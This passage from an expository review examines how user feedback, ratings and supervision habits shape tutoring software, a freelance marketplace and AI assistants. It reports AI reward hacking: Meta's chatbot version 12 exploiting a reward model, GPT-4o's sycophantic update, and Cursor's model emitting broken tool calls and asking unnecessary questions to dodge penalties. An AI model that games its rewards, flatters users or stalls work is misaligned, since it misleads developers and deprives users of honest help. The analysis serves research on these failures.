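| Gamed often | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |
| Never seen gaming, with similarly low first scores | 24 | 7% | 68% |

Pupils who often gamed the software knew much less to begin with, which accounts for part of the gap. They still finished 24 points behind pupils who started equally low, but there were only eight frequent gamers, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Across all the pupils, gaming was still linked to lower scores after controlling for initial scores and general achievement.

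It still doesn't show that gaming caused the low scores. Talking about the maths with the teacher or a classmate also went with lower scores (r = −0.24), and pupils who gamed did more of it. Pupils who are stuck probably look for help wherever they can find it, whether by talking or by gaming, and a test before the lesson doesn't fully measure how stuck they will get. Baker and colleagues suggest that some pupils game because they have come to believe that effort won't help them.

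Gaming varies with the lesson as well as the pupil. Baker reports in *Closing the Loop* that several features of a lesson predict gaming, such as a lack of text added to make problems more interesting. If a class games more in March than in October, the pupils may have discovered how the hints work, or the March lesson may be dull.

The classroom study lasted only two class periods, so it can't show how pupils learn to game the software. It also left out pupils who missed any part of it. With records of the same pupils over a school year, researchers could compare each pupil's results on lessons where she gamed and lessons where she didn't. This would remove the effect of stable differences between pupils, such as confidence, but she may still game most on the lessons she finds hardest. To find out whether pupils learn to game, a school could randomize the order of lessons and check whether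 pupils game more on the same lesson when it comes later in the year.

For records this long, software has to replace the observers. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) describes two approaches, fixed rules and machine-learned models that look for patterns such as rapid guessing. A developer might flag answers given in under three seconds, or several hint requests in quick succession. Either approach can fail when pupils adapt. In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues identify one difficulty, which is that each new group of pupils may develop its own strategies. A detector trained on last year's pupils can then find less gaming this year because the pupils game differently.

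### What a copied answer does to the tutor's estimate

Tutoring programs choose exercises by estimating what each pupil knows. A standard method is *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, one of three that Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Student Gaming Behaviors on Learner Modeling*, tested against simulated gaming. For each skill, it uses four probabilities: *L*, that the pupil already knows the skill; *s*, that she slips and gets an answer wrong despite knowing it; *g*, that she guesses right without knowing it; and *t*, that she learns it during one exercise. After a correct answer, the program updates *L* in two steps:

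*L*′ = *L*(1 − *s*) / [*L*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *L*)*g*]

next *L* = *L*′ + (1 − *L*′)*t*.

Suppose *L* is 0.3, *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.1. A correct answer raises *L*′ to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the allowance for learning raises the next *L* to 0.69. This increase is reasonable if the pupil worked out the answer. But if she copied it from the last hint, she would have been right whether or not she knew the skill, so her answer is no evidence that she knew it. Unless the hint taught her something, the estimate should have stayed at 0.3.

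Two more copied answers raise it to 0.92 and then 0.98. A program that moves pupils on at 0.95 will give her harder exercises that depend on a skill she probably doesn't have.

The program could instead count every request for a hint as a wrong answer. In the example, the estimate would fall from 0.3 to 0.15. That may suit a pupil who is lost, but it is unfair to one who knows the skill and clicks through the hints because that is faster than typing. The program will give her more practice she doesn't need, which will give her more reason to click through it.

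Gaming can also affect pupils who never do it, because developers fit *s*, *g* and *t* to everybody's records. If many pupils copy answers, more of the correct answers in the records will come from pupils who don't know the skill, and the fitted *g* will rise. If *g* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, an honest pupil who starts at 0.3 needs seven correct answers in a row to pass 0.95, up from three.

To estimate the damage from gaming, Liu and colleagues took records from two maths tutoring programs, altered up to half of the training data to imitate gaming, and tested the retrained models on unaltered data. They measured how well each model distinguished questions that pupils would get right from those they would get wrong. Simulated careless guessing lowered this measure by 15.2% on average. Simulated hint abuse, which they could test on only one of the programs, lowered it by 1.8%, and simulated systematic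 trial and error made almost no difference.

Copying answers may do more harm than its small measured effect suggests, because the measure depends only on how a model ranks answers by their likelihood of being correct. If copying raised every estimate by a similar amount, the ranking would stay the same, but pupils would all leave the topic too early. Liu and colleagues leave the effect on estimates of mastery to future work. The large effect of guessing is partly a product of the simulation, which imitated guessing by turning correct answers into wrong ones, whereas real pupils sometimes guess correctly.

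Most pupils who copy an answer presumably just want to finish the lesson. Liu and colleagues treat gaming as a kind of data poisoning, but poisoning, as defined earlier, is aimed at other people.

### Ratings that rise faster than satisfaction

While pupils who game a tutor do so for their own benefit, employers in one online labour market changed their feedback largely for the sake of the people they were rating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied this marketplace in *Reputation Inflation*. Employers there hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars. The share of jobs that earned a perfect score rose from 33% at the start of the records to 85% by 2016.

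Ratings may have risen because freelancers got better, because poor ones left (survivorship), or because the platform improved at matching people to jobs. To separate these explanations from lower standards, Filippas and colleagues looked for other signs of how satisfied employers were.

For a time, the platform also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same freelancer again, and promised not to show the answer to freelancers or other employers. About 15% said "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not rehire the freelancer, 28% still gave about four stars or more in public. By June 2014, the private question asked for a score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, these scores fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly. The same employers gave both ratings for the same jobs,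 so a change in the mix of users can't explain why the two moved in opposite directions.

The other sign came from the employers' written comments, which covered the whole period. Filippas and colleagues trained a program to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. Between 2006 and 2016, the average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average predicted rating reached only 4.25. On this measure, about two thirds of the rise was inflation. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at 35–45% or more.

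Filippas and colleagues regard the newer figure as a lower limit, because comments can inflate too. But the figure could also be too high. Many comments reveal little about how satisfied an employer was, so the program's predictions stay close to the average of the years it was trained on. If the program detected only half of a real improvement, the predicted rise of 0.29 stars would correspond to a true rise of 0.58, and inflation would account for only about a third of the total.

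A simpler comparison gives strong evidence that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. This one-star increase was larger than the rise in the overall average over the whole decade.

### When private scores began to count

Filippas and colleagues explain the inflation by the harm that a bad rating does. In their model, an employer who received bad work gains *b* from being honest. A bad rating costs the freelancer *D* in future pay, and the employer feels a fraction *c* of that loss, out of sympathy or because the freelancer may complain. The employer gives a false good rating if

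*b* ≤ *c* × *D*.

*D* depends on how honest other employers are. Suppose that half of the freelancers do good work 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. If all employers are honest, freelancers with a good rating do good work 68% of the time on average and those with a bad rating 32%, a difference of 36 points. If almost all employers give good ratings regardless of the work, a good rating carries almost no information, and freelancers who have one do good work about 50% of the time. Those with a bad rating still do good work 32% of the time, so the difference is only about 18 points.

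In this basic model, inflation therefore reduces the penalty for a bad rating, which slows further inflation. In the paper's verbal explanation, by contrast, the same low score does more damage as high ratings become normal, so employers become more reluctant to give it. A model with only good and bad ratings can't represent that process, in which four stars gradually change from praise to a complaint.

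A change in the platform's policy let the researchers test whether potential harm to freelancers affects the scores they receive. In March 2015, the platform began to show freelancers' average private scores on their profiles. It updated each average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to rise at once, while the comments barely changed.

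Among employers and freelancers with fewer than 25 jobs, private scores rose by 0.17 points out of 10 relative to the scores predicted from the comments. The rise was 0.14 points when the researchers compared each employer only with their own earlier scores, so at most about a sixth of the 0.17-point rise came from a changed mix of employers. The researchers' preferred estimate is an immediate rise of 0.07 points, followed by about 0.01 more each month.

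The changes are small, and there was no control group because the platform switched everyone at once. But they help explain the employers' motive. Fear of revenge doesn't easily explain the rise, because freelancers didn't know who had scored them. Employers apparently didn't want to hurt the freelancers, much as some players of the ultimatum game gave up money so that an AI would treat strangers fairly. Filippas and colleagues mention another possibility, that freelancers began telling employers how much the private scores now mattered.

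Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals, but without a second measure of satisfaction, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise was inflation. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation where people rate films or other products, because a bad rating harms no one they have dealt with. The same reasoning would apply to a thumbs-down for a chatbot.

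Following the same employers over time removes differences between cohorts, but the work they commission can still change. An employer who once ordered simple data entry and now orders complex software may give different ratings even if their standards are the same. To rule this out, the platform could ask a fixed panel of employers to rate the same sample of finished jobs every year. Because the jobs would be identical, a rise in ratings would mean that the panel's standards had changed.

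### Long-standing users of an AI assistant

Employers' standards changed in the labour market, and the skill of people using AI assistants may change too. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report by the company behind the chatbot Claude, examined a week of conversations from February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

| Comparison | Lead of long-standing users in successful conversations |
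|---|---|
| All conversations | about 5 percentage points |
| Within the same narrow task | about 3 points |
| Also allowing for the model, type of use and country | about 4 points |

Task choice therefore explains some of the raw difference, but not most of it. Long-standing users use Claude more for their jobs, write prompts that take more education to understand, and are more likely to refine an answer step by step instead of handing over the whole task.

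Anthropic considers learning by doing a plausible explanation, but acknowledges that survivorship and cohort differences could produce the same pattern. In an invented example of survivorship, 1,000 people sign up for a service. Half of them succeed in 80% of their conversations, the other half in 60%, and nobody improves. Six months later, 90% of the more successful half are still using the service, but only 30% of the less successful half. If they all hold the same number of conversations, those who remain succeed 75% of the time, 5 points more than the 70% for a new group of the same kind. Comparing people within the same task would not remove this lead if the more successful half were better at every task.

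The comparison within tasks could also miss real learning. Users who learn what Claude does badly may stop asking for it, as players in Suhr and Artzi's game came to give simpler instructions. Their success rate then rises, but an analysis that holds the task fixed leaves this improvement out.

Claude judged which conversations were successes by reading them. Practised users may state their aims more clearly or say when something has worked, and either would make their successes easier to recognise. A novice may accept a wrong answer and leave satisfied, which could look like a success. Without an independent check on the results, practised users' lead could be larger or smaller than the table shows.

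How long someone has used a tool is also distinct from how well they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude edits files and runs commands. Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task, so an experienced engineer could count as a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. Firm evidence, such as passing tests, showed success in 15% of sessions with apparent novices and 28–33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. However, the ratings and outcomes came from the same transcripts, so a user may have seemed less expert because the session went wrong.

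The report also found that novices give up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those with apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of the others. A developer who trained a tool only on sessions that ended in finished work would miss many of the cases in which it served beginners worst, so the training data would have survivorship bias even if all the users stayed with the product.

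### What an approval tells the developer

As users gain experience, they also change how they supervise the tool. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, but users could let it approve actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by Claude between messages from the user.)

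Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and intervene when something goes wrong. If so, not objecting means something different for each group. In the invented figures below, Claude makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions.

| Who is supervising | Actions that pass | Mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| A novice who approves each action and spots 2 mistakes | 98 | 8 (8.2%) |
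| An expert who approves each action and spots 7 mistakes | 93 | 3 (3.2%) |
| An expert on automatic approval who watches and stops 5 mistakes | 95 | 5 (5.3%) |
| An expert on automatic approval who isn't watching | 100 | 10 (10%) |

If a system treated every action that passed as a good one, it would learn from almost the same number of examples in each row, but the quality of those examples would differ by a factor of three. It would learn most from the expert who checks each action by hand, but users tend to stop doing this as they gain experience.

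Experience may also make users less careful when they approve actions manually. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve the requests by reflex. In one study, 1,053 paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, the figures suggest that knowing the subject and being used to the tool can have opposite effects, since an expert can recognise more mistakes but may stop looking for them after hundreds of requests.

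Interruptions are also hard to interpret. When Claude sorted the reasons for them, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17% of cases Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Interruptions may also rise only because users have become more experienced. If the share of experienced users grew from 20% to 60%, interruptions would rise from 5.8% to 7.4% of turns at the rates above, even if the quality of Claude's work stayed the same.

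Individual users may not have changed in the way these averages suggest. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a programming tool that heavily may have preferred automatic approval from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention, and that some of the shift may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

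Researchers could partly test whether individual users change by following the same accounts from their first session. If people who later became heavy users were already approving automatically in their first 50 sessions, the rise in automatic approval would mostly reflect differences between users. The analysis would need to include accounts that became inactive, up to their last session, so that researchers could compare the early habits of users who left with those of users who stayed.

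But the model also changes while tracked users gain experience. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and success on their hardest tasks doubled. By December, the staff had both more practice and newer models. Comparing old and new users in a single week avoids this problem, since everyone has access to the same models, but it brings back the differences between cohorts. Leaving a random sample of accounts on an older model, as in the crossed design, would separate the effect of practice from that of the upgrade.

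The product's settings would also have to stay the same. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Someone who approved each action by hand in July and none in September may simply have accepted the new default.

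## Developers' reports on training chatbots with user feedback

Several companies have described what happened when they used users' reactions to train a chatbot or a programming tool. Some of the problems they report can arise even if users never change their habits. A model can learn to get more thumbs-up without giving better answers, and the totals then look much as they would if users had become more generous. The companies are reporting on their own products and mostly give relative changes without the underlying numbers.

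### Meta's social chatbot

Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted conversations that people would choose to continue, so correct answers mattered less than in a general assistant. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. After the launch, each version went through roughly the same cycle:

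1. The team logs conversations with the current version, filters them for privacy and safety, and selects a varied sample.
2. Trained annotators see a conversation with two possible replies and choose the more engaging one.
3. A reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices. Separate models learn to predict what users do, such as giving a thumbs-up or sending another message within ten minutes.
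4. The team trains the chatbot to imitate replies with high scores, and then applies reinforcement learning.
5. A week-long A/B test compares the new version with the old one.

The comparison uses two measures of engagement:

breadth = average share of periods in which a user was active

depth = total engagement / number of users who were active at all.

Depth can fall even if nobody chats less. Suppose 40 out of 100 users send 30 messages each in a week, and a new version leads another 10 to send 5 each. The total rises from 1,200 to 1,250 messages, but depth falls from 30 to 25 because the average now includes more casual users. Breadth would rise because more people are chatting.

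Seven of the eight versions released after the launch did better than the version they replaced. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Novelty could account for some of these gains over a single week, particularly for version 10, in which the chatbot began sending pictures without being asked. Engagement kept growing over the nine months, but Nie and colleagues say the model updates don't explain all the growth. A holdout group on an early version would have shown how much of each gain lasted.

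### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 was the exception.

| Change from the previous version | Version 11 | Version 12 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | +4.47% | +0.05% | +8.8% |
| Depth | +18.2% | −2.9% | +11.2% |

Before the release, the reward model trained on users' conversations scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, scored version 12 higher in only 43.7% of comparisons.

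Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the first reward model couldn't score reliably. This can happen even if the reward model's errors are random. Suppose ten replies are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.5 points too high on average, because choosing the highest-scoring reply means choosing the one with the largest positive error. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection many times, so it can raise the score long after the replies have stopped improving.

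Users didn't have to change for this to happen. Meta assigned the versions at random, so the difference came from the new model.

Version 12 also used many more emojis than most versions, which the team saw as one of its faults. But version 11 had a similar increase in emojis and one of the largest gains in engagement, so emojis alone don't explain version 12's results well.

Meta now aims for a win rate of about 60%, treats anything above 65% as a warning, and checks whether the two reward models disagree. The next three versions followed these rules, and engagement rose again. This is encouraging, but the limits are based on a single clear failure.

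A chatbot can also pick up a habit without being rewarded for it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier replies in the conversations it trained on. A version that uses many emojis can thus pass its style on to its successor through logged conversations. The team now cleans up these conversations before training.

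### Why Meta kept thumbs-up out of reinforcement learning

The predictors of thumbs-up and of continued chat mostly ranked versions in the same order as the annotators' reward model. Nie and colleagues still decided against using the predictors as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

Users often give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions. A model trained to predict these ratings gives low scores to useful questions and high scores to wordy answers.

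Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learns to reward pleasantries.

Some kinds of conversation get a much larger share of positive ratings than others. Suppose that 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play and 50% in requests for pictures. If the two are equally common, a predictor that uses only the kind of conversation will predict ratings correctly 70% of the time without assessing the reply. A chatbot could then raise its score by turning a request for a picture into flirtation.

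Finally, the predictors relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. A user who is already happy is more likely to press thumbs-up, so an ordinary reply in a cheerful conversation may score higher than an excellent one in a tense conversation.

All four are either biases present from the start or effects of the mix of conversations, not results of users adapting. Reinforcement learning makes them worse because it searches for replies that exploit them.

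Meta used the two most reliable predictors, for thumbs-up and continued chat, only as extra scores when choosing replies for the chatbot to imitate. This limits the damage from a biased predictor, which can pick the wrong reply from a small set of candidates but can't keep moving the chatbot towards stranger replies.

Nie and colleagues tried and dropped some signals, including the "love" reaction. Han and co-authors, whose work on Meta's users appeared in 2025, had trained a chatbot to get more of these reactions. Hearts increased by 28%, but only about 10 in 10,000 messages had received one before, so the increase amounts to about three more per 10,000. The training also changed the thousands of replies that nobody reacted to. The version that closed with "Bye! Sending Love!" fits the bias towards endings. If people tend to give hearts when they say goodbye, a chatbot can get more hearts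 by saying goodbye more affectionately, without any change in how users react.

### Do old labels and conversations go out of date?

Meta's reward models did much worse on new data than on data from the period they were trained on. Each model was trained on all batches up to the month in the table's first column. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the reply annotators chose, where guessing would give 0.5.

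| Trained on data up to (2024) | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

These figures are for replies to stored conversations. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, the September model's accuracy fell from 0.608 to between 0.50 and 0.51 on later batches, which is little better than guessing.

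The labels came from annotators, whose guidelines stayed almost the same, so this does not show that users' tastes had changed. Users could affect the results only through what they wrote in the stored conversations. The replies had changed too, because newer versions of the chatbot had written some of them.

Different material in each batch is a more likely explanation for the drop in accuracy than a steady change in annotators' taste. If standards had moved a little each month, the September model should have done worse on the December batch than on the October one, but its accuracy was about the same on both. The December model also did as well on the September batch as the September model had, so the newer labels didn't contradict the older ones. Memorisation could explain some of the drop too, if a model's test on its own batch overlapped with its training data. Meta could check whether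 standards had changed by asking its current annotators to rejudge a sample of the September comparisons.

Recent conversations were more useful for training than older ones. Starting from the same model, Nie and colleagues trained one copy on conversations with the latest version of the chatbot and another on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. A stored conversation contains the user's messages and an earlier chatbot's replies, so the test doesn't show which had gone out of date. Users may have moved on to new topics or learned to write better prompts, but the new model may also have learned outdated patterns from the older chatbot's replies.

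### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI used ratings as a reward. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the new version praised almost any idea, even a harmful one. By 29 April the company had withdrawn the update for free users, and The Decoder (2025) reported that it planned to finish withdrawing it for paying users later that day.

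OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its longer account said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model sycophantic, or excessively flattering. A passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* adds that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery under control.

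An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 2 on the main reward and 0 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 1 and 1.5. If the thumbs-up score has weight *w* and the main reward has weight 1 − *w*, the totals are

frank answer = 2(1 − *w*)

flattering answer = (1 − *w*) + 1.5*w* = 1 + 0.5*w*.

Training favours the frank answer as long as *w* is below 0.4. If one change raises *w* from 0 to 0.3, the frank answer still scores higher, by 1.4 to 1.15. If a second change then weakens the main reward enough to make *w* effectively 0.45, the flattering answer scores higher, by about 1.23 to 1.1, even though users rate both kinds of answer exactly as before.

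OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop it from releasing a sycophantic model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because the A/B test results were good. The A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so this part of the test wasn't an independent check.

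### Do users reward flattery?

The good A/B results suggest that many users liked the flattering model at first, but they may have been rating other changes in the update. The complaints don't show how users in general felt, since they came from people who chose to complain. Some users may have enjoyed each compliment but still come to dislike a chatbot that praised everything. The press reports show that the model approved of dangerous ideas, but not that users gave those replies a thumbs-up.

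Meta's finding about farewells is more specific evidence that pleasantries attract ratings. A direct test would randomly assign users a frank or a flattering answer to the same question, with the same facts in both. The company could count ratings immediately, then ask users to rate the answer again a week later, once they had acted on the advice.

Such a test would also help separate a model that exploits the signal from users who change it. If a share *f* of answers is flattering, and users give a thumbs-up to flattering answers at rate *a* and to frank ones at rate *b*, then

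overall thumbs-up rate = *f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*.

Learning to flatter raises a model's *f*, while *a* falls as users tire of flattery. In the invented figures below, the fall in *a* hides the rise in *f*.

| | At first | After the model learns to flatter | After users tire of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 flattering answers | 6 | 6 | 4.4 |
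| Thumbs-up per 1,000 frank answers | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Thumbs-up per 1,000 answers overall | 4.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 |

A developer who saw only the last row would think the model had improved and then got worse, although its answers were the same in the last two columns. Sorting the answers by type would reveal the change, but flattering answers may become more extreme over time. The developer would therefore need to show the same few stored answers to comparable users each month.

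OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Its account is consistent with the model having learned to exploit user ratings, which could have happened without users changing how they rated responses.

### Programming tools that retrain within hours

Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, retrains some of its models far more often than Meta did. For Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. One model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and people typed as much as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected fewer. A higher acceptance rate alone would have been weaker evidence of improvement, since a tool can raise it by making only obvious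 suggestions.

Cursor describes releasing a new version every five hours of Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, in an announcement that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Cursor turns live use into training rewards and argues that real users are better for this than simulated ones, because a simulation always gets some behaviour wrong. In Peng and colleagues' survey, simulated Netflix users steered their recommendations far more than real users did, which supports Cursor's argument.

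According to a summary on daily.dev, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The fall in complaints is good evidence of improvement only if Cursor compared the two versions at the same time on similar users. Otherwise, people may just have given up complaining.

The summary also mentions two ways the model exploited its rewards. It learned to produce broken tool calls (the commands it uses to edit files or run programs) to avoid negative rewards. This could work if, for example, the training data left out failed calls, so that a bad edit was penalised but a broken command was not. It also learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, since it couldn't be penalised for a bad edit it hadn't made.

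Meta's thumbs-up predictor had the opposite fault and scored clarifying questions too low. Whether a chatbot trained on user feedback asks too many questions or too few may therefore depend more on how the developer turns reactions into rewards than on what users want.

Retraining every five hours produces nearly 150 versions a month, so users adapt more slowly than the model and could in principle lead, in Zrnic and colleagues' sense. Frequent retraining also means that the feedback always concerns a recent version. But users carry habits from one version to the next. A programmer who has learned to ask for small edits will keep doing so, and the feedback on every new version will reflect that habit.

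### Treating users' corrections as the right answer

A programmer who corrects a suggestion gives more information than one who only rejects it. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used such corrections to train a code-completion tool with over 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. When the tool makes a suggestion, the system stores the code just before and after the cursor. It tracks the code between them until the programmer edits another file or changes the surrounding code, then treats the code there at that point as the right answer. A language model shortens this code to the length of a single suggestion, and further checks remove faulty or unsafe examples. Dong and colleagues then train the tool to produce the remaining code from the original context.

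The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months as the team refined this process. A version for users outside the company showed a similar rise, from 25% to 37.6%. These figures suggest that the method works, but the five-month comparison also includes the effect of anything users learned in that time. Programmers may learn to pause where the tool tends to be right and type quickly where it tends to be wrong, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the model stayed the same.

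A tool that suggests less can have a higher share of its suggestions accepted, and Dong and colleagues trained theirs to stay silent when no code was needed, although they call their measures impossible to game. In relative terms, the acceptance rate at Tencent Cloud rose by 39%, while the tool's share of all code rose by only 9%, from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the tool had kept suggesting as much code as before, the two should have risen by similar amounts. It probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, as Cursor's new model did. That may well be better for programmers, but it means the rise in the acceptance rate overstates how much more the tool contributes.

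The method also assumes that the code people keep is correct. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix before a deadline. It may also contain the tool's own mistakes, because the method treats accepted suggestions that nobody changes as correct. A programmer who starts to trust the tool and checks its suggestions less carefully will leave more of its errors in the code it learns to imitate.

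### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users often explain what was wrong in their next message. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use that message without first turning it into a rating. They take the model's original answer and calculate how likely the model would have been to write each piece of it if it had known what the user would say next. For the *i*-th piece *y*ᵢ of an answer to conversation *x*, followed by the user's message *o*, the training signal is

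*A*ᵢ = log [ P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier pieces) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier pieces) ].

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers with a whole sentence, and the user complains. Suppose, for illustration, that the model originally gave a 60% probability to continuing after "YES", but would have given only 3% if it had seen the complaint. The signal for continuing is then log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes continuing less likely. Training barely changes the probability of "YES", which would have been about the same with or without the complaint.

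The researchers trained several small models on about 14,000 real conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. The table shows the results for one of the models, both with this training and with training on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Benchmark | Before training | Conversations with feedback | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
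| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard questions, mostly maths and code | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and a smaller model lost 1.2 points on the hard questions while gaining 8.2 on general helpfulness. Still, the results are useful evidence to weigh against Liu, Zhang and Choi's finding that the content of user feedback helps on short questions but not on long ones.

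The method can also adapt to a user whose preferences change. When a simulated user switched from wanting short, casual answers to wanting detailed, professional ones after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed what it had learned. But the simulated user expressed its preferences without exaggeration, and a real user who exaggerates her complaints to get a stronger response would make the model overcorrect. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer such a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time, because the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from hostile feedback.

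Another difficulty is that users don't always object to a bad answer. If the next message is about something else, the training signal is close to zero, which is usually sensible, but occasionally it is slightly positive, as if changing the subject were mild approval. A user who has learned that complaining doesn't help, and so changes the subject, would then slightly reinforce the bad answers she no longer complains about.

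### Automatic judges that overlook what users notice

Developers often use another language model to judge whether training has helped, and this can make user feedback look less valuable than it is. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases in which the answer revised with the user's remark fixed the problem and the answer revised without it did not. They then asked a strong language model which answer was better.

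| Who revised the answer | Judge chose the fixed answer, real conversations | Judge chose the fixed answer, deliberately spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Large model | 34% | 55% |
| Small model | 54% | 81% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a coin toss. But with real conversations and the large model, it picked the fixed answer only about a third of the time. The researchers suspect that models are bad at recognising mistakes they can't correct themselves. In a related test with spoiled answers, a model acting as judge chose correctly in 88% of cases where it could repair the answer without help and 72% of cases where it needed the user's remark.

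If they are right, a developer who relies on such judges may discard the feedback that adds something new. The 55% is better evidence than the more striking 34%, because the 34% comes from real conversations, where the automatic check of which answers had fixed the problem was less reliable.

### Users who say thank you for a failure

A merely polite remark from a user can mislead a model. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this in 127 simulated runs of small language models, over weeks of daily retraining. In most runs, a model worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and a simulated customer reacted to each purchase. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp varied the judge and regularly tested the model on 50 shopping tasks it never trained on.

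| What decided which attempts to learn from | Average score on day 14 | Average score on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 | 62 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 | – |
| A program that read customers' reactions | 23 | – |
| A stricter program that first checked for a clear verdict | 45 | 15 |
| No training | 14 | – |

The rows come from several experiments, and customers reacted in more varied ways in the two reading-program experiments than in those with the self-judging and untrained models. The average of 23 covers five runs, two of which reached 55 and 57, while the other three dropped to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In those three, the program had wrongly classified one to three polite farewells as praise. For example, one customer who got nothing thanked the model warmly for trying and left, and the model learned to repeat what it had done.

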